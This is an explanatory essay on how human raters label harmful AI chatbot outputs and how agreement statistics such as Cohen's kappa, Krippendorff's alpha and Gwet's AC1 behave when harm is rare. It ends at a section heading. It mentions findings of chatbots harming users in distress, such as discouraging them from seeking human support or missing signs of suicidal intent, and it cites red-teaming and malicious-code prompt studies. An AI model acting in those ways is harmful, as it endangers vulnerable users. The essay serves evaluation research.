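# Agreement Statistics and Discussion-Based Coding for Human Labels of Harmful AI Outputs

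## Human labels of harmful outputs and two ways to check them

To test the safety of an AI system, evaluators collect its outputs and have people use written rules to label each one as harmful or not. Published claims about how often a chatbot does harm, or whether a new version does less harm than the old one, depend on these labels. Careful people can label the same output differently, so research teams usually offer some evidence that their labels are reliable. Some teams have several people label the same outputs independently, then report a statistic that measures how much they agreed. Others divide the outputs among their members and discuss the doubtful ones.

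A team might have to mark 1,000 chatbot replies to users in distress as harmful or not. Many will be easy to mark, but others will divide readers. For example, a user might write that nobody would miss him, and the chatbot answers warmly, promises to be there at any hour, and never asks whether he is thinking of suicide. One reader marks the reply harmful because the chatbot missed a warning sign, while another marks it safe because nothing in it would push him toward suicide. Experts also disagree. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 model replies involving serious mental health situations and agreed 71 to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

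### What the labels are for

When a team does not yet know what kinds of harm to look for, it can use labeling to find them. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), researchers read transcripts of people talking with AI companions and coded each turn, allowing more than one code. They had to decide what counted as harm. They coded a user's distress as a "relational harm" only if it had a meaningful link to the AI, and not if the user was merely telling the chatbot about troubles from elsewhere. In this kind of work, a single clear instance of a new harm is a result, and it matters little how many more the transcripts contain.

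Raters' mistakes can greatly distort the team's estimate of the harm rate when harm is rare. If the raters mark 60 of the 1,000 replies harmful, the team reports a rate of 6%. But suppose only 10 replies are really harmful, and the raters catch all 10 but also wrongly mark 2% of the 990 safe ones. That adds about 20 false marks, so the team reports 3% instead of 1%. OpenAI similarly warns that small differences in how it measures rare events can change its estimates a lot. One of those estimates is that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

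Labels also let a team compare models. OpenAI's experts found 52% fewer undesired answers from a new version of GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Some labeling errors make the measured rates of harmful replies wrong without changing the comparison. If raters miss one harmful reply in five from both models and make no other mistakes, both rates will be too low, but the ratio between them will be correct. Errors that affect one model more than the other, however, distort the comparison. If the strictest rater happens to read mostly the old model's replies, the new model will look safer than it is.

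The remaining use of human labels is to train or check an automated judge, a language model that labels outputs in place of human raters. Developers can train the judge on human labels or give it the written rules as a prompt. Either way, they need to check whether it labels as people would by comparing its labels with human ones, called reference labels. In an early trial of VERA-MH, an open-source test in which a language model grades chatbots' conversations with simulated users at risk of suicide, this comparison showed a leniency that could not have been seen from the judge's output alone. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that the judge gave the top grade, "Best Practice", in 88% of its ratings, while clinicians gave it in 46% of theirs.

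Such a check can rely on a single human coder. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), one member of the research team coded 111 replies without seeing the judge's codes. The researchers then excluded from their analysis the fields on which that person and the judge agreed too little, including whether a reply had accepted the user's wish to talk only to the chatbot.

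### Reliability, validity and the terms around them

An item is what a rater labels. In the running example, it is one chatbot reply together with the conversation before it, but other evaluators use different items. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), doctors rated a single user message and the response that followed it. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, the later validation of VERA-MH, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had clinicians grade whole conversations of up to 20 turns on five separate dimensions. The choice of item can change the label, because a reply that looks acceptable alone may look much worse as the sixth evasion in a row. Shaffer and Ruis stress in *How We Code*, a guide to coding practice, that even splitting a conversation into turns is the researcher's decision and not a natural division of the data.

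"Rater" and "coder" both mean a person who assigns labels to items; qualitative researchers use "coder" because they call the labels codes. The codebook is the written set of definitions, rules and examples that raters work from. A codebook for the 1,000 replies could borrow from *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), which has one code for whether the model names the specific danger in the user's message (a list of helplines does not count) and another for whether it conveys empathy or concern. The VERA-MH codebook also grades the behavior it describes. A chatbot that discourages a user from seeking human support is rated "High Potential for Harm" on that dimension, even if it does so only once and the rest of the conversation is good. Shaffer and Ruis advise pairing each definition with examples that are not obvious, since raters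 rarely need help with obvious ones.

All this writing aims at a construct, the property that a label is meant to capture, which here is harmfulness. Nobody observes harmfulness directly, just as an examiner marking an IQ test doesn't observe intelligence directly. McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019) use the IQ comparison in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research* to make the point that an instrument only ever fits its construct approximately.

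Labels can therefore lack reliability or validity. Reliability is the degree to which labelling the same items again, by other raters or at another time, gives the same labels. Validity is the degree to which the labels capture the construct and support the conclusion that someone draws from them. Labels can be reliable without being valid. For example, a codebook might count any reply with a crisis-line number as safe. Two raters could apply that rule to all 1,000 replies and disagree on almost none, but they would both mark as safe a reply that gives the number and then agrees with the user that her family would be better off without her.

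Bentley and colleagues measured something close to this in automated judges. They ran each of four judge models five times on the same 90 conversations, and on Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement coefficient on which 1 is perfect consistency and 0 is what chance would give, each model agreed with itself at 0.92 or higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.97. Yet it caught only 77.4% of the cases that the clinicians had graded "High Potential for Harm", so it missed more than one in five, and would go on missing mostly the same ones however often anybody reran it. ("Missed" here means missed by the clinicians' standard, which is itself a set of human labels and open to the same questions.)

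Reliability also depends on who repeats the coding. *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding* (Halpin, 2024) distinguishes between coding that outsiders could reproduce using the codebook and coding that only the team that wrote the codebook can reproduce. All six of Bentley's clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company behind VERA-MH. They trained together and received feedback after every 30 conversations. They agreed well, with an alpha of 0.77, but that figure does not measure how well six clinicians from elsewhere would agree if they had only the written form.

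### The two practices

In independent double coding, two or more raters label the same items without seeing each other's labels. For the 1,000 replies, two raters would each label all of them, and the team would compute an agreement coefficient from their labels before any discussion. Bentley and colleagues had three clinicians grade each conversation, rotated the raters and hid from them which chatbot they were grading. The three clinicians were unanimous on 336 of the 450 gradings (90 conversations on five dimensions), split two to one on 113 and gave three different answers on one. A coefficient summarises the raters' agreement but does not settle the disputed cases, so the team also needs a rule for choosing one label per item. Bentley and colleagues used the majority grade, and the psychologist's grade for the one three-way split.

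In split coding with discussion, the coders agree on a codebook and then divide the items, so four coders would take 250 replies each. Each coder labels alone and brings doubtful replies to a meeting, where the group decides the label and may rewrite the rule that caused the trouble. If they discuss 80 replies, the other 920 keep the label of the one person who read them. This requires 1,000 readings plus the meetings, instead of 2,000 readings, and all four coders think hard about the most difficult cases. But the team can't calculate an agreement coefficient, because no reply has labels from two people working independently. The meetings also miss errors that a coder makes without feeling any doubt, because the coder doesn't bring those replies to the group.

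Many studies combine agreement statistics with discussion. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) analysed 800 user reviews that complained of harassment by a companion chatbot. Annotators coded samples, discussed their disagreements and refined the codebook until their agreement was satisfactory, and then one annotator coded the rest. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three raters independently relabelled 20 of 516 posts for suicide risk and agreed almost perfectly. The researchers acknowledge that this is evidence that clinicians other than the codebook's author can follow it, but does not estimate the reliability of the other 496 labels, which rest on one person's judgement. When McDonald and colleagues surveyed other researchers' methods, two of them coded the same 100 papers, checked their agreement, discussed the differences and divided the remaining papers between them.

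Writers use the same terms for different procedures. Delve's *Team-Based Qualitative Analysis*, a guide from a vendor of coding software, uses "consensus coding" when the whole team codes the same transcripts and then compares results, and "split coding" when members code different transcripts and then meet to review the coded excerpts. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, uses "consensus coding" for the discussion held after two coders had independently labelled a sample of 150. Bentley's "clinician consensus" is a majority vote without discussion. Coulston, Lynch and Vears (2025), in *Collaborative coding in inductive content analysis*, find that writers often use "consensus coding" for work that aims at high agreement statistics, and that some treat it as interchangeable with "co-coding" and "collaborative coding", which usually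 have a different aim. "Agreement" also has more than one meaning. McDonald and colleagues use it for what coders reach by reconciling their differences in discussion, whereas an agreement coefficient normally measures how far they agreed beforehand.

From here on the terms have these meanings, whatever a given study calls its own procedure:

- *Double coding*: two or more raters label the same items, each without seeing the other's labels.
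- *Split coding*: the coders divide the items, so that one person only reads most of them.
- *Discussion-based coding*: any procedure in which coders settle definitions or individual labels by talking them through. Split coding with discussion is one form, and discussion after double coding is another.
- *Adjudication*: a designated person or panel decides the label where raters disagree. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), for instance, two raters accepted in advance that the more experienced one's label would stand.

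"Consensus coding" does not appear on the list because it could mean nearly any of them.

### Where the practices come from

Double coding with an agreement coefficient is part of traditional content analysis, which counts categories in texts. The researcher fixes the categories, coders sort the material into them, and the finding is the number of items in each category. That number is of little use if a second coder would have produced a different one, so researchers in this tradition measure agreement between coders. Two of the coefficients still in use, Scott's pi and Cohen's kappa, date from 1955 and 1960. The practice rests on what methodologists call a positivist view, which holds that the text has a property that competent observers should all be able to detect in the same way.

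Discussion-based coding is mainly used in interpretive research, where the aim is to find the categories. In grounded theory, which Glaser and Strauss set out in 1967, researchers read the material, propose categories, compare new material with them and revise them. Richards and Hemphill (2018), in *A practical guide to collaborative qualitative data analysis*, describe a version for teams. Members read a few transcripts each, write memos, draft a codebook from the memos, try it on new material and discuss discrepancies until they reach consensus. The method aims for consistency without measuring it numerically. Coulston and colleagues go further and argue that an agreement coefficient would be inappropriate for their kind of analysis. In their view, two analysts bring different experience to a text, so their first readings will probably differ, and each may be "correct". The analysts discuss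 their readings to reach a richer shared understanding.

Discussion is also more common than reliability statistics in at least one neighbouring field, human-computer interaction. McDonald and colleagues examined 251 qualitative papers from two of the field's conferences between 2016 and 2018 and found that 55% described some way of reaching agreement and 13% reported a reliability statistic.

Studies of chatbots draw on both traditions, sometimes in a single project. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), which examined how people use role-playing chatbots, coders settled their disagreements in meetings and computed no coefficient. Their stated reason was that they wanted to understand the diversity of users' experience, not quantify it. That reason suits their aim, but it would not cover a team that coded the same way and then reported that 6% of replies were harmful. *How Students (Really)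 Use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which was not about harm, openly used its categories for quantitative analysis. The team developed categories for students' messages through iterative coding, checked a language model's labels against the human ones, and used the categories in statistical models of who keeps using the tool. Once categories enter a calculation, the content analyst's worry about a second coder applies again. Halpin has the opposite complaint, that teams which only want to know whether their own members agree compute a coefficient anyway and risk an illusion of rigour.

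Two teams might both report a harm rate of 6% for the 1,000 replies. One double-coded every reply and publishes an agreement coefficient of 0.77. The other split the replies four ways and discussed 80 of them. Each practice might entitle an evaluator to claim that other raters with the same codebook would also arrive at about 6%, that the replies behind the 6% really are harmful, or only that the team has found some kinds of harm that do occur. These claims need different evidence, so a team can have good grounds for only one of them.

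## How agreement coefficients work

Suppose two raters labeled the same 1,000 chatbot replies. They agreed that 20 were harmful and 950 were harmless. Each rater also marked 15 replies harmful that the other marked harmless.

| | Rater B: harmful | Rater B: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: harmful | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Rater A: harmless | 15 | 950 | 965 |
| Total | 35 | 965 | 1,000 |

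Percent agreement is the share of items on which the raters chose the same label, here 970 of 1,000, or .97. It is easy to understand, but it can mislead because some of the agreement may be chance. If each rater had marked 35 replies at random, both would have marked about one of the same replies and left about 931 of the same replies unmarked, so they would still have agreed on roughly 932 of the 1,000. McDonald and colleagues report a general consensus that percent agreement alone is not acceptable for this reason.

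### Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa

Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters got beyond that random level. With Po for the observed agreement and Pe for the agreement expected by chance, the formula is:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

If raters A and B mark shares pA and pB of the items as harmful, then Pe = pA × pB + (1 − pA) × (1 − pB). In the table both shares are .035, so Pe = .035² + .965² = .932, and kappa = (.970 − .932) / (1 − .932) = .56. The raters had 30 disagreements, 56% fewer than the roughly 68 expected if they had marked items at random at these rates. Kappa is 1 when raters agree on everything, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

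A simpler measure, agreement within each class, shows where these raters differ. They gave 70 harmful marks between them, and 40 of those were on replies that both had marked harmful, so agreement on the harmful class is 40/70, or .57. Agreement on the harmless class is 1,900/1,930, or .98. When harm is this rare, kappa is close to the agreement on the harmful class, because nearly all the harmless labels would have matched by chance.

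Cohen's kappa works for exactly two raters. Fleiss' kappa handles three or more, provided that every item has the same number of labels. Its observed agreement is the share of rater pairs that agree on each item, averaged over all items. A two-to-one split among three raters therefore counts as one-third agreement. The expected agreement is p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of harmful labels among all the raters' labels. Scott's pi uses the same pooled share for two raters, whereas Cohen's kappa uses a separate share for each rater.

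### Krippendorff's alpha

Alpha starts from disagreement. It is 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De the disagreement expected by chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives a short form for two raters, yes-or-no labels and no gaps in the data:

alpha = 1 − (n − 1) × d / (n1 × n0)

Here n is the number of labels (2,000, since two raters each labelled the same 1,000 replies), d is the number of replies they labelled differently (30), and n1 and n0 are the numbers of harmful and harmless labels (70 and 1,930). The result is 1 − (1,999 × 30) / (70 × 1,930) = .56, the same as kappa to two decimals.

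For two raters, alpha nearly equals Cohen's kappa in this table but not in general, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing coefficients for language data, describes them as mathematically equivalent. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) shows that alpha matches the pooled coefficients of Scott and Fleiss, apart from a small correction that shrinks as the number of labels grows. The difference between alpha and kappa matters when one rater is stricter than the other. If rater A marks 400 of the 1,000 replies and rater B marks only 100, all of them among A's 400, Cohen's kappa is .29 and alpha is .20. Alpha is lower because pooling penalizes the difference between the raters' rates, which Cohen's formula takes as given. For harm labels the lower figure seems fairer, since one of these raters would report a harm rate of 40% and the other 10%.

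*Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) proposes alpha as the standard measure. Alpha is appealing largely because it works with any number of raters, with missing labels, and with both graded labels and plain categories. Krippendorff's example has four observers and 12 items, with seven of the 48 labels missing. Items with only one label are excluded because there is no second label to compare, so alpha can't measure agreement when coders divide the items and each item gets only one label.

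For graded labels, the researcher decides how much each disagreement counts, so confusing the best grade with the worst can count more than confusing two neighbouring grades. This choice can change the result. In Krippendorff's example, alpha is .743 if the values 1 to 5 are treated as names, .815 if they are treated as ranks and .849 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers.

### Gwet's AC1

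The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 in 2001 for data on which raters nearly always agree and kappa is low all the same. It has the form of kappa with a different chance term:

AC1 = (Po − Pg) / (1 − Pg), with Pg = 2p(1 − p)

Here p is the average share of items that the raters mark harmful. Vach and Gerke (2023) explain where the term comes from in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. Gwet supposes that raters are certain about some items and flip a fair coin for the others. On an item where at least one of them flips a coin, they match half the time. Nobody knows how many such items there are, so Gwet approximates their share by 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when the raters mark half the items harmful and close to 0 when they mark almost none. Multiplying this share by the one-half chance of a match gives the term 2p(1 − p).

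In the table, p is .035 and Pg is .068, so AC1 = (.970 − .068) / (1 − .068) = .97. The same labels therefore give a coefficient of .56 or .97, depending on how the researcher defines chance agreement.

### Scores, and which coefficient suits which data

Some teams score severity on a numeric scale, such as 0 to 100. The usual agreement statistic for these scores is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of total variance that comes from real differences between items rather than from differences between raters or random error. James lists six common versions. Some describe the reliability of one rater's score, and others that of an average over several raters, which is normally higher. Some measure only consistency, so the ICC doesn't fall if one rater always scores ten points above another, while others measure absolute agreement and count that gap as disagreement. Readers can't tell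 from "ICC = .80" alone which version was used.

| Coefficient | Raters | Labels | Allows missing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Two, or an average over pairs | Categories | Only items with two labels count |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Categories (a weighted version takes ordered grades) | No |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more | Categories | No |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Categories, ranks or numbers | Yes |
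| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more | Categories (AC2 takes ordered grades) | Yes |
| ICC | Two or more | Numeric scores | Yes |

These calculations make sense only if the raters work independently, because copied labels produce the same table as independent agreement. The instructions must also stay fixed, and both raters must judge the same reply with the same conversation before it. If the team rewrites its codebook after reply 400, one coefficient will mix labels made under two sets of rules, so Halpin starts the calculation only once the team will add no more codes. Krippendorff describes reliability data as a duplicate of the process that generates the real data. If raters are unusually careful during the check, or get easier replies than usual, the coefficient won't apply to the labels the study uses.

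### Why rare harm lowers kappa

The same 30 disagreements produce a higher kappa when harmful replies are more common. If both raters mark 485 replies harmful, each alone marks 15 more, and both mark 485 harmless, percent agreement is still .97, but expected agreement falls to .50 and kappa rises to .94. Kappa is higher because 30 disagreements are few relative to the 500 replies each rater has now marked harmful, but many relative to the earlier 35.

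The table below compares the two cases with a third, in which each rater marks 35 of the 1,000 replies at random. It also includes PABAK, a version of kappa that always sets the expected agreement to .5.

| | Rare harm (20, 15, 15, 950) | Even mix (485, 15, 15, 485) | Random marking of 35 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | .97 | .97 | .93 |
| Cohen's kappa | .56 | .94 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | .56 | .94 | 0 |
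| Gwet's AC1 | .97 | .94 | .93 |
| PABAK | .94 | .94 | .86 |
| Agreement on the harmful class | .57 | .97 | .04 |

Kappa can fall in this way even if the raters are just as skilled as before. Suppose two raters each catch 90% of harmful replies, wrongly mark 2% of harmless ones, and make their errors independently. If 500 of the 1,000 replies are harmful, the raters will agree on about 89% of the set, and kappa will be .78. If only 20 are harmful, they will agree on about 96%, but kappa will be .42. In the second set, each rater catches 18 harmful replies but also wrongly marks about 20 harmless ones, and the two raters hardly ever make that mistake on the same reply. AC1 instead rises from .78 to .95. All of these figures depend on the set of replies as well as on the raters.

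Statisticians dispute whether this makes kappa defective. Critics call it a paradox that raters can agree almost always and still get a low kappa. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives Gwet's diagnosis that kappa's formula for expected agreement is inadequate. This criticism has merit, because the formula compares the raters with two people who label every item at random, and real raters don't do that. Most of the 950 harmless replies were probably easy, and the raters agreed on them because they had read them. AC1 gives more credit for easy agreement because its chance term can't exceed .5.

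AC1 also has some empirical support. Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013) computed both coefficients on personality disorder diagnoses of 67 patients in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*. Halpin cites the study as finding AC1 more reliable, especially where a disorder was rare. Menzner and Leidner point to simulations by Konstantinidis and colleagues in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa.

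Vach and Gerke answer that AC1 measures something else. If two raters with the same rate p label independently, 2p(1 − p) is the probability that they *disagree*, so AC1 compares an observed agreement with an expected disagreement. As a result, AC1 can be high when the raters' labels are unrelated, as in the .93 for random marking. Vach and Gerke also give a case in which two raters each call 90% of items positive and agree on 80%. That is the lowest agreement possible at those rates, because the raters never both label the same item negative. Kappa is −.11 and AC1 is .76. They are also not persuaded that AC1 is less biased, because Gwet measured bias as the distance from a "true" value defined within his own framework. They think the complaints about kappa are exaggerated and that any reasonable measure has to depend on prevalence.

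Vach and Gerke have the stronger argument for labels of rare harm. The team wants to know whether its raters find the same harmful replies, and a score of .97 is only slightly higher than the .93 for random marking. But a low kappa doesn't prove that raters were careless, and kappas from sets with different harm rates are not comparable.

Whether agreement that something is absent should count also depends on the task. Menzner and Leidner contrast two cases. Engineers who inspect an aircraft leave most boxes on the defect checklist empty, and confirming that a defect is absent is part of their work. People who look at a drawing that could be a rabbit or a duck disagree about those two animals but agree that it shows no others. Adding more animals to the list therefore raises their agreement, even though they still disagree about the rabbit and the duck. A team that adds obviously harmless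 replies, such as recipes, to its 1,000 replies would raise its percent agreement in much the same way.

The same issue arises when a codebook has separate codes for several kinds of harm and the team wants one overall figure for agreement. Menzner and Leidner show that if the team scores each code yes or no and combines the results in a pooled coefficient of the Fleiss or alpha type, each code gets a weight of 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of replies it applies to. A code that applies to half the replies counts about 25 times as much as one that applies to 1%. The overall figure may be high even if raters disagree about the rarest harm, so the team should report each code separately.

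Xie (2013) notes that different coefficients often give conflicting results on the same data, so researchers can pick the most flattering one. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient in advance, then reporting it with the raw agreement, the prevalence of each label and at least one alternative. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) comes close to this by reporting alpha, kappa for each pair of judges and percent agreement, on the grounds that safety labels are often so skewed that alpha and kappa are hard to interpret alone.

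*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, also reports several measures but gives more weight to the favourable ones. Two annotators checked samples from each stage of the study's pipeline and judged most of them correct. In some subsets kappa was 0.000 because one annotator chose the same label every time. The paper treats this as an artefact of prevalence and takes the high AC1 and raw agreement as evidence of strong reliability. That conclusion is too strong for those subsets. If one annotator approves everything and the other approves 95%, kappa is 0 and AC1 is about .95, and both values would be the same if the first annotator had stopped reading. Even if all her labels are right, they don't show that she would have noticed an error.

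### When almost every label is the same

*A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (Young and Moody, 2026) gives the extreme case. Five language models sorted 3,133 prompts into two categories, and each prompt's consensus label was the one that at least three models chose. In one subset, all 473 prompts got the same consensus label, yet Fleiss' kappa was −0.001.

Young and Moody attribute the kappa of −0.001 to a lack of variation in the labels, and the arithmetic supports this. When nearly all labels are the same, expected agreement is close to 1, so raters have almost no room to exceed it. If all 473 prompts had five valid labels, two or three dissenting votes out of 2,365, each on a different prompt, would produce −0.001. With no dissenting votes, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so kappa is undefined. Young and Moody report a kappa of 1.000 for another subset,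 in which all five models gave all 320 prompts the same label. A few dissenting votes among more than two thousand can therefore change the reported kappa from 1 to about 0.

Over the whole bank, where the two categories were about equally common, Fleiss' kappa was .876, calculated from only the 2,488 prompts for which all five models returned a valid label. The other 645 prompts kept their majority label but were excluded from the calculation, so the coefficient doesn't measure agreement on them.

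### What OpenAI's 71 to 77% means

OpenAI reports that its clinicians reached the same verdict on a response 71 to 77% of the time. This is percent agreement, which isn't corrected for chance. OpenAI gives no agreement coefficient. It also doesn't report how many clinicians rated each response or the share of responses they marked undesired, which is needed to calculate kappa.

Suppose two clinicians agree on 75% of responses. If each marks half the responses undesired, the agreement expected by chance is .50 and kappa is (.75 − .50) / .50 = .50. If each marks 15% undesired, expected agreement is .15² + .85² = .745, and kappa is .005 / .255, or about .02. In the second case, the clinicians agree barely more often than they would if each had marked 15% of responses at random.

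The true share of responses marked undesired was probably not very low, because OpenAI chose difficult cases that were likely to elicit undesired responses. OpenAI also describes the reliability as "fair", which on the widely used Landis and Koch scale means a kappa between .21 and .40. Agreement of 75% would give a kappa in that range if the clinicians marked roughly 20 to 30% (or 70 to 80%) of responses undesired. But OpenAI doesn't say that it meant "fair" in this sense.

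The missing share also matters when comparing models. Suppose the clinicians marked 50% of the old model's answers undesired and 24% of the new model's, a 52% drop. If they agreed on 75% of the answers from each model, kappa would be .50 for the old model and about .31 for the new one. The new model's labels would look less reliable only because it had produced fewer undesired answers.

How OpenAI counted agreement could also change the figure if more than two clinicians rated a response. In the VERA-MH validation, for example, all three clinicians gave the same grade 75% of the time, but pairs of clinicians agreed 83% of the time on average.

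### Where the thresholds come from

On the scale Landis and Koch published in 1977, a kappa up to .20 is slight, .21 to .40 fair, .41 to .60 moderate, .61 to .80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. McDonald and colleagues point out that Landis and Koch themselves called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as "useful benchmarks". By 2019 the 1977 paper had about 46,000 citations on Google Scholar.

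Krippendorff's limits are stricter. He writes that it is "customary to require" an alpha of at least .800, and that .667 is the "lowest conceivable limit" where tentative conclusions are acceptable. McDonald and colleagues, who quote this passage, observe that researchers have accepted such levels without strong empirical evidence. Halpin lists some guides that recommend at least .8 or .9 and one that recommends .8 on 95% of the codes, but he would let the threshold depend on the purpose of the research.

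A fixed threshold also favours teams whose items are evenly mixed. The raters with a kappa of .56 are "moderate" on the Landis-Koch scale and fall below Krippendorff's lower limit, while the raters with the even mix pass easily, though both pairs disagreed on 30 replies in 1,000. Reporting AC1 doesn't solve this. An AC1 of .97 would count as "almost perfect", but Vach and Gerke argue that nobody should apply these labels to AC1, because Landis and Koch wrote them for kappa and AC1 is usually higher. A high value on any of these scales would be evidence of reliability, not of validity.

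### Why a coefficient needs an interval

A coefficient is an estimate from a sample of items, and another sample would give a different value. For the raters with a kappa of .56, the standard large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about .41 to .70. This interval covers all of the "moderate" range and about half of the "substantial" range. It also includes Krippendorff's lower limit of .667, so we can't tell from these data whether the raters meet it.

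The width of the interval depends mainly on the 50 replies, out of a thousand, that at least one rater marked harmful. With the even mix, a thousand replies give an interval of .92 to .96. If the team had double-coded only 200 replies with the original proportions, the interval would run from roughly .24 to .87. How many replies a team needs depends on what it will use the labels for. James also recommends intervals because they help readers judge whether a difference in agreement between two tasks or groups could be due to sampling.

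Calculating a confidence interval for kappa needs care when there are more than two raters. According to Gwet, in *Large Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, some widely used software includes a variance formula for Fleiss' kappa that is invalid for building confidence intervals. Gwet proposes a replacement. Young and Moody instead used a bootstrap, drawing prompts at random from their own data, with replacement, 10,000 times to see how much kappa varied. The interval for the whole bank was narrow, from .862 to .888. For the 473 prompts with one consensus label, it was −0.003 to 1.000, probably because some of the redrawn samples contained none of the dissenting votes. With an interval that wide, we can learn almost nothing about the raters from this subset, so its kappa of −0.001 does not mean that they failed.

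Even a narrow interval of this kind covers only the luck of which items the team sampled, not the choice of raters.

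## Does agreement show that labels are valid?

Published evaluations often treat agreement as evidence of validity. *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests language models acting as counsellors, is a recent example. Two experts judged 100 dialogues harmful or harmless, and a language model scored the same dialogues for severity. The model's verdicts matched the experts' 78 to 87% of the time, with kappas of .33 to .39. The paper concludes that its severity scale "captures clinically meaningful distinctions" in harm.

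The argument behind a conclusion like this has four premises:

1. The raters worked independently.
2. They agreed more often than chance would explain.
3. The best explanation of their agreement is some property of the items that they all noticed.
4. That property is the harm the evaluation is about.

If all four are true, the labels are valid. This is a sensible way to reason, because unrelated mistakes rarely coincide.

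Shaffer and Ruis give the strongest argument that agreement is evidence of validity. They treat kappa as a measure of how far apart two raters' understandings of a code are. Nobody can check either understanding against the correct one, and Shaffer and Ruis deny that there is a single correct one. But they argue that if the two understandings are close together, the code's meaning is probably close to both, so a high kappa leaves little uncertainty about that meaning. This inference can fail because two raters who have drifted in the same direction are also close together. Shaffer and Ruis partly guard against this by counting agreement as evidence that a code fits a theory only if the raters know the theory, and as evidence that it fits a community only if at least one rater comes from that community.

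### Independent raters and unrelated errors

The argument that agreement shows validity depends on raters' errors being unrelated. Raters who work separately can still make the same mistakes, because they usually share a codebook and a training session, and often an employer. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated how harmful models' responses were, and the researchers discarded each person's ratings of responses to prompts that person had written. This prevents bias from raters wanting their own attacks to succeed, but it can't remove any mistaken habits that all 17 share.

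If two raters agree on 97% of yes-or-no labels, exactly one of them is wrong on each of the remaining 3%, so their average accuracy is at most 98.5%. If their errors are unrelated and both raters have the same accuracy, a, on harmful and harmless items, then a² + (1 − a)² = .97, and a is either .985 or .015. The raters could therefore be nearly always right or nearly always wrong, and we choose the first answer because we already trust them. If their errors are related, their accuracy could be anywhere between .015 and .985. *Validity Inferences from Interobserver Agreement* (Uebersax, 1989) works out fuller models, which give a direct estimate of accuracy for some rating processes and only an upper bound for others.

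Coefficients directly test only the premise about chance, and even then a single coefficient may not cover the labels that matter. In the red-teaming study, alpha was .799 overall, but it was .818 for responses from GPT-4o and only .534 for those from Claude Sonnet 3.5. Differences in how varied each model's responses were may explain some of that gap. Still, anyone who uses the labels to compare the two models depends on both figures. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which had people rate the harmfulness of responses from eight model releases, found generally strong agreement and almost no extreme mismatches. The raters disagreed most often about whether a response was "not at all" or "mildly" harmful. A coefficient for ordered grades treats that as a small disagreement, but the distinction determines which responses are counted when a team reports the share with any harm.

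The figures in *MHSafeEval* have a similar weakness. The paper stresses that the model caught 91.5 to 95.2% of the dialogues that the experts called harmful. Suppose the experts called 80 of the 100 dialogues harmful, and the model flagged 74 of those and 12 of the 20 harmless ones. It would then have caught 92.5% of the harmful dialogues and matched the experts on 82% of all dialogues, with a kappa of .37. These results all fall within the reported ranges, yet the model would be poor at distinguishing harmful dialogues from harmless ones, because it would have flagged most of the harmless ones.

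### How raters agree on the wrong label

Raters with the same blind spot can agree almost perfectly. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 replies to users in distress are harmful. In 40 of them the chatbot says something dangerous, and in the other 20 it responds kindly but overlooks a sign of suicidal intent. Two raters who have learned to look for dangerous statements each mark 38 of the 40, with 37 in common, and none of the 20. Their kappa is .97, but they report a harm rate of 3.8% instead of 6%. If the team hires a third rater who recognises all 60, her kappa with each of the others will be only .76, so screening raters by their agreement with colleagues would remove the most accurate one.

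Raters can also agree because they both rely on a visible feature that usually accompanies safe replies, such as a disclaimer. Suppose 200 replies answer requests for malicious software, and 100 of them are harmful because they contain working code. Sixty of those 100 also carry a warning about law and ethics, and two hurried raters treat any reply with a warning as safe. Both mark the 40 working programs without a warning as harmful. Each also marks two of the other 60 because she overlooked the warning, but they mark different ones. Their kappa is .94, and each reports that 21% of the replies are harmful when the true figure is 50%. On the four replies they disagree about, the rater who missed the warning gave the right label, so settling those cases by their shared rule would make the labels less accurate.

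A team can also raise agreement by narrowing the codebook to make it easier to apply. Suppose the first codebook for the 1,000 replies calls a reply harmful if it could raise the user's risk of suicide. Two raters each mark 65 replies as harmful, of which 48 truly are, and 40 replies are marked by both. Their kappa is .59. The team finds this too low and restricts the rule to replies that name a method or encourage an attempt. Each rater now marks 15 replies, all truly harmful, and 14 are marked by both, so kappa rises to .93. But each rater's errors also rise, from 29 (12 missed harmful replies and 17 false alarms) to 45, all of them missed harmful replies. The reported rate of harmful replies falls from 6.5% to 1.5%.

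Narrowing a codebook can be the right choice. If the team wants to know how often a chatbot names methods or encourages attempts, the new labels are better than the old ones. But it is a mistake to keep calling the result a rate of harmful replies.

### The study of harmful programming answers

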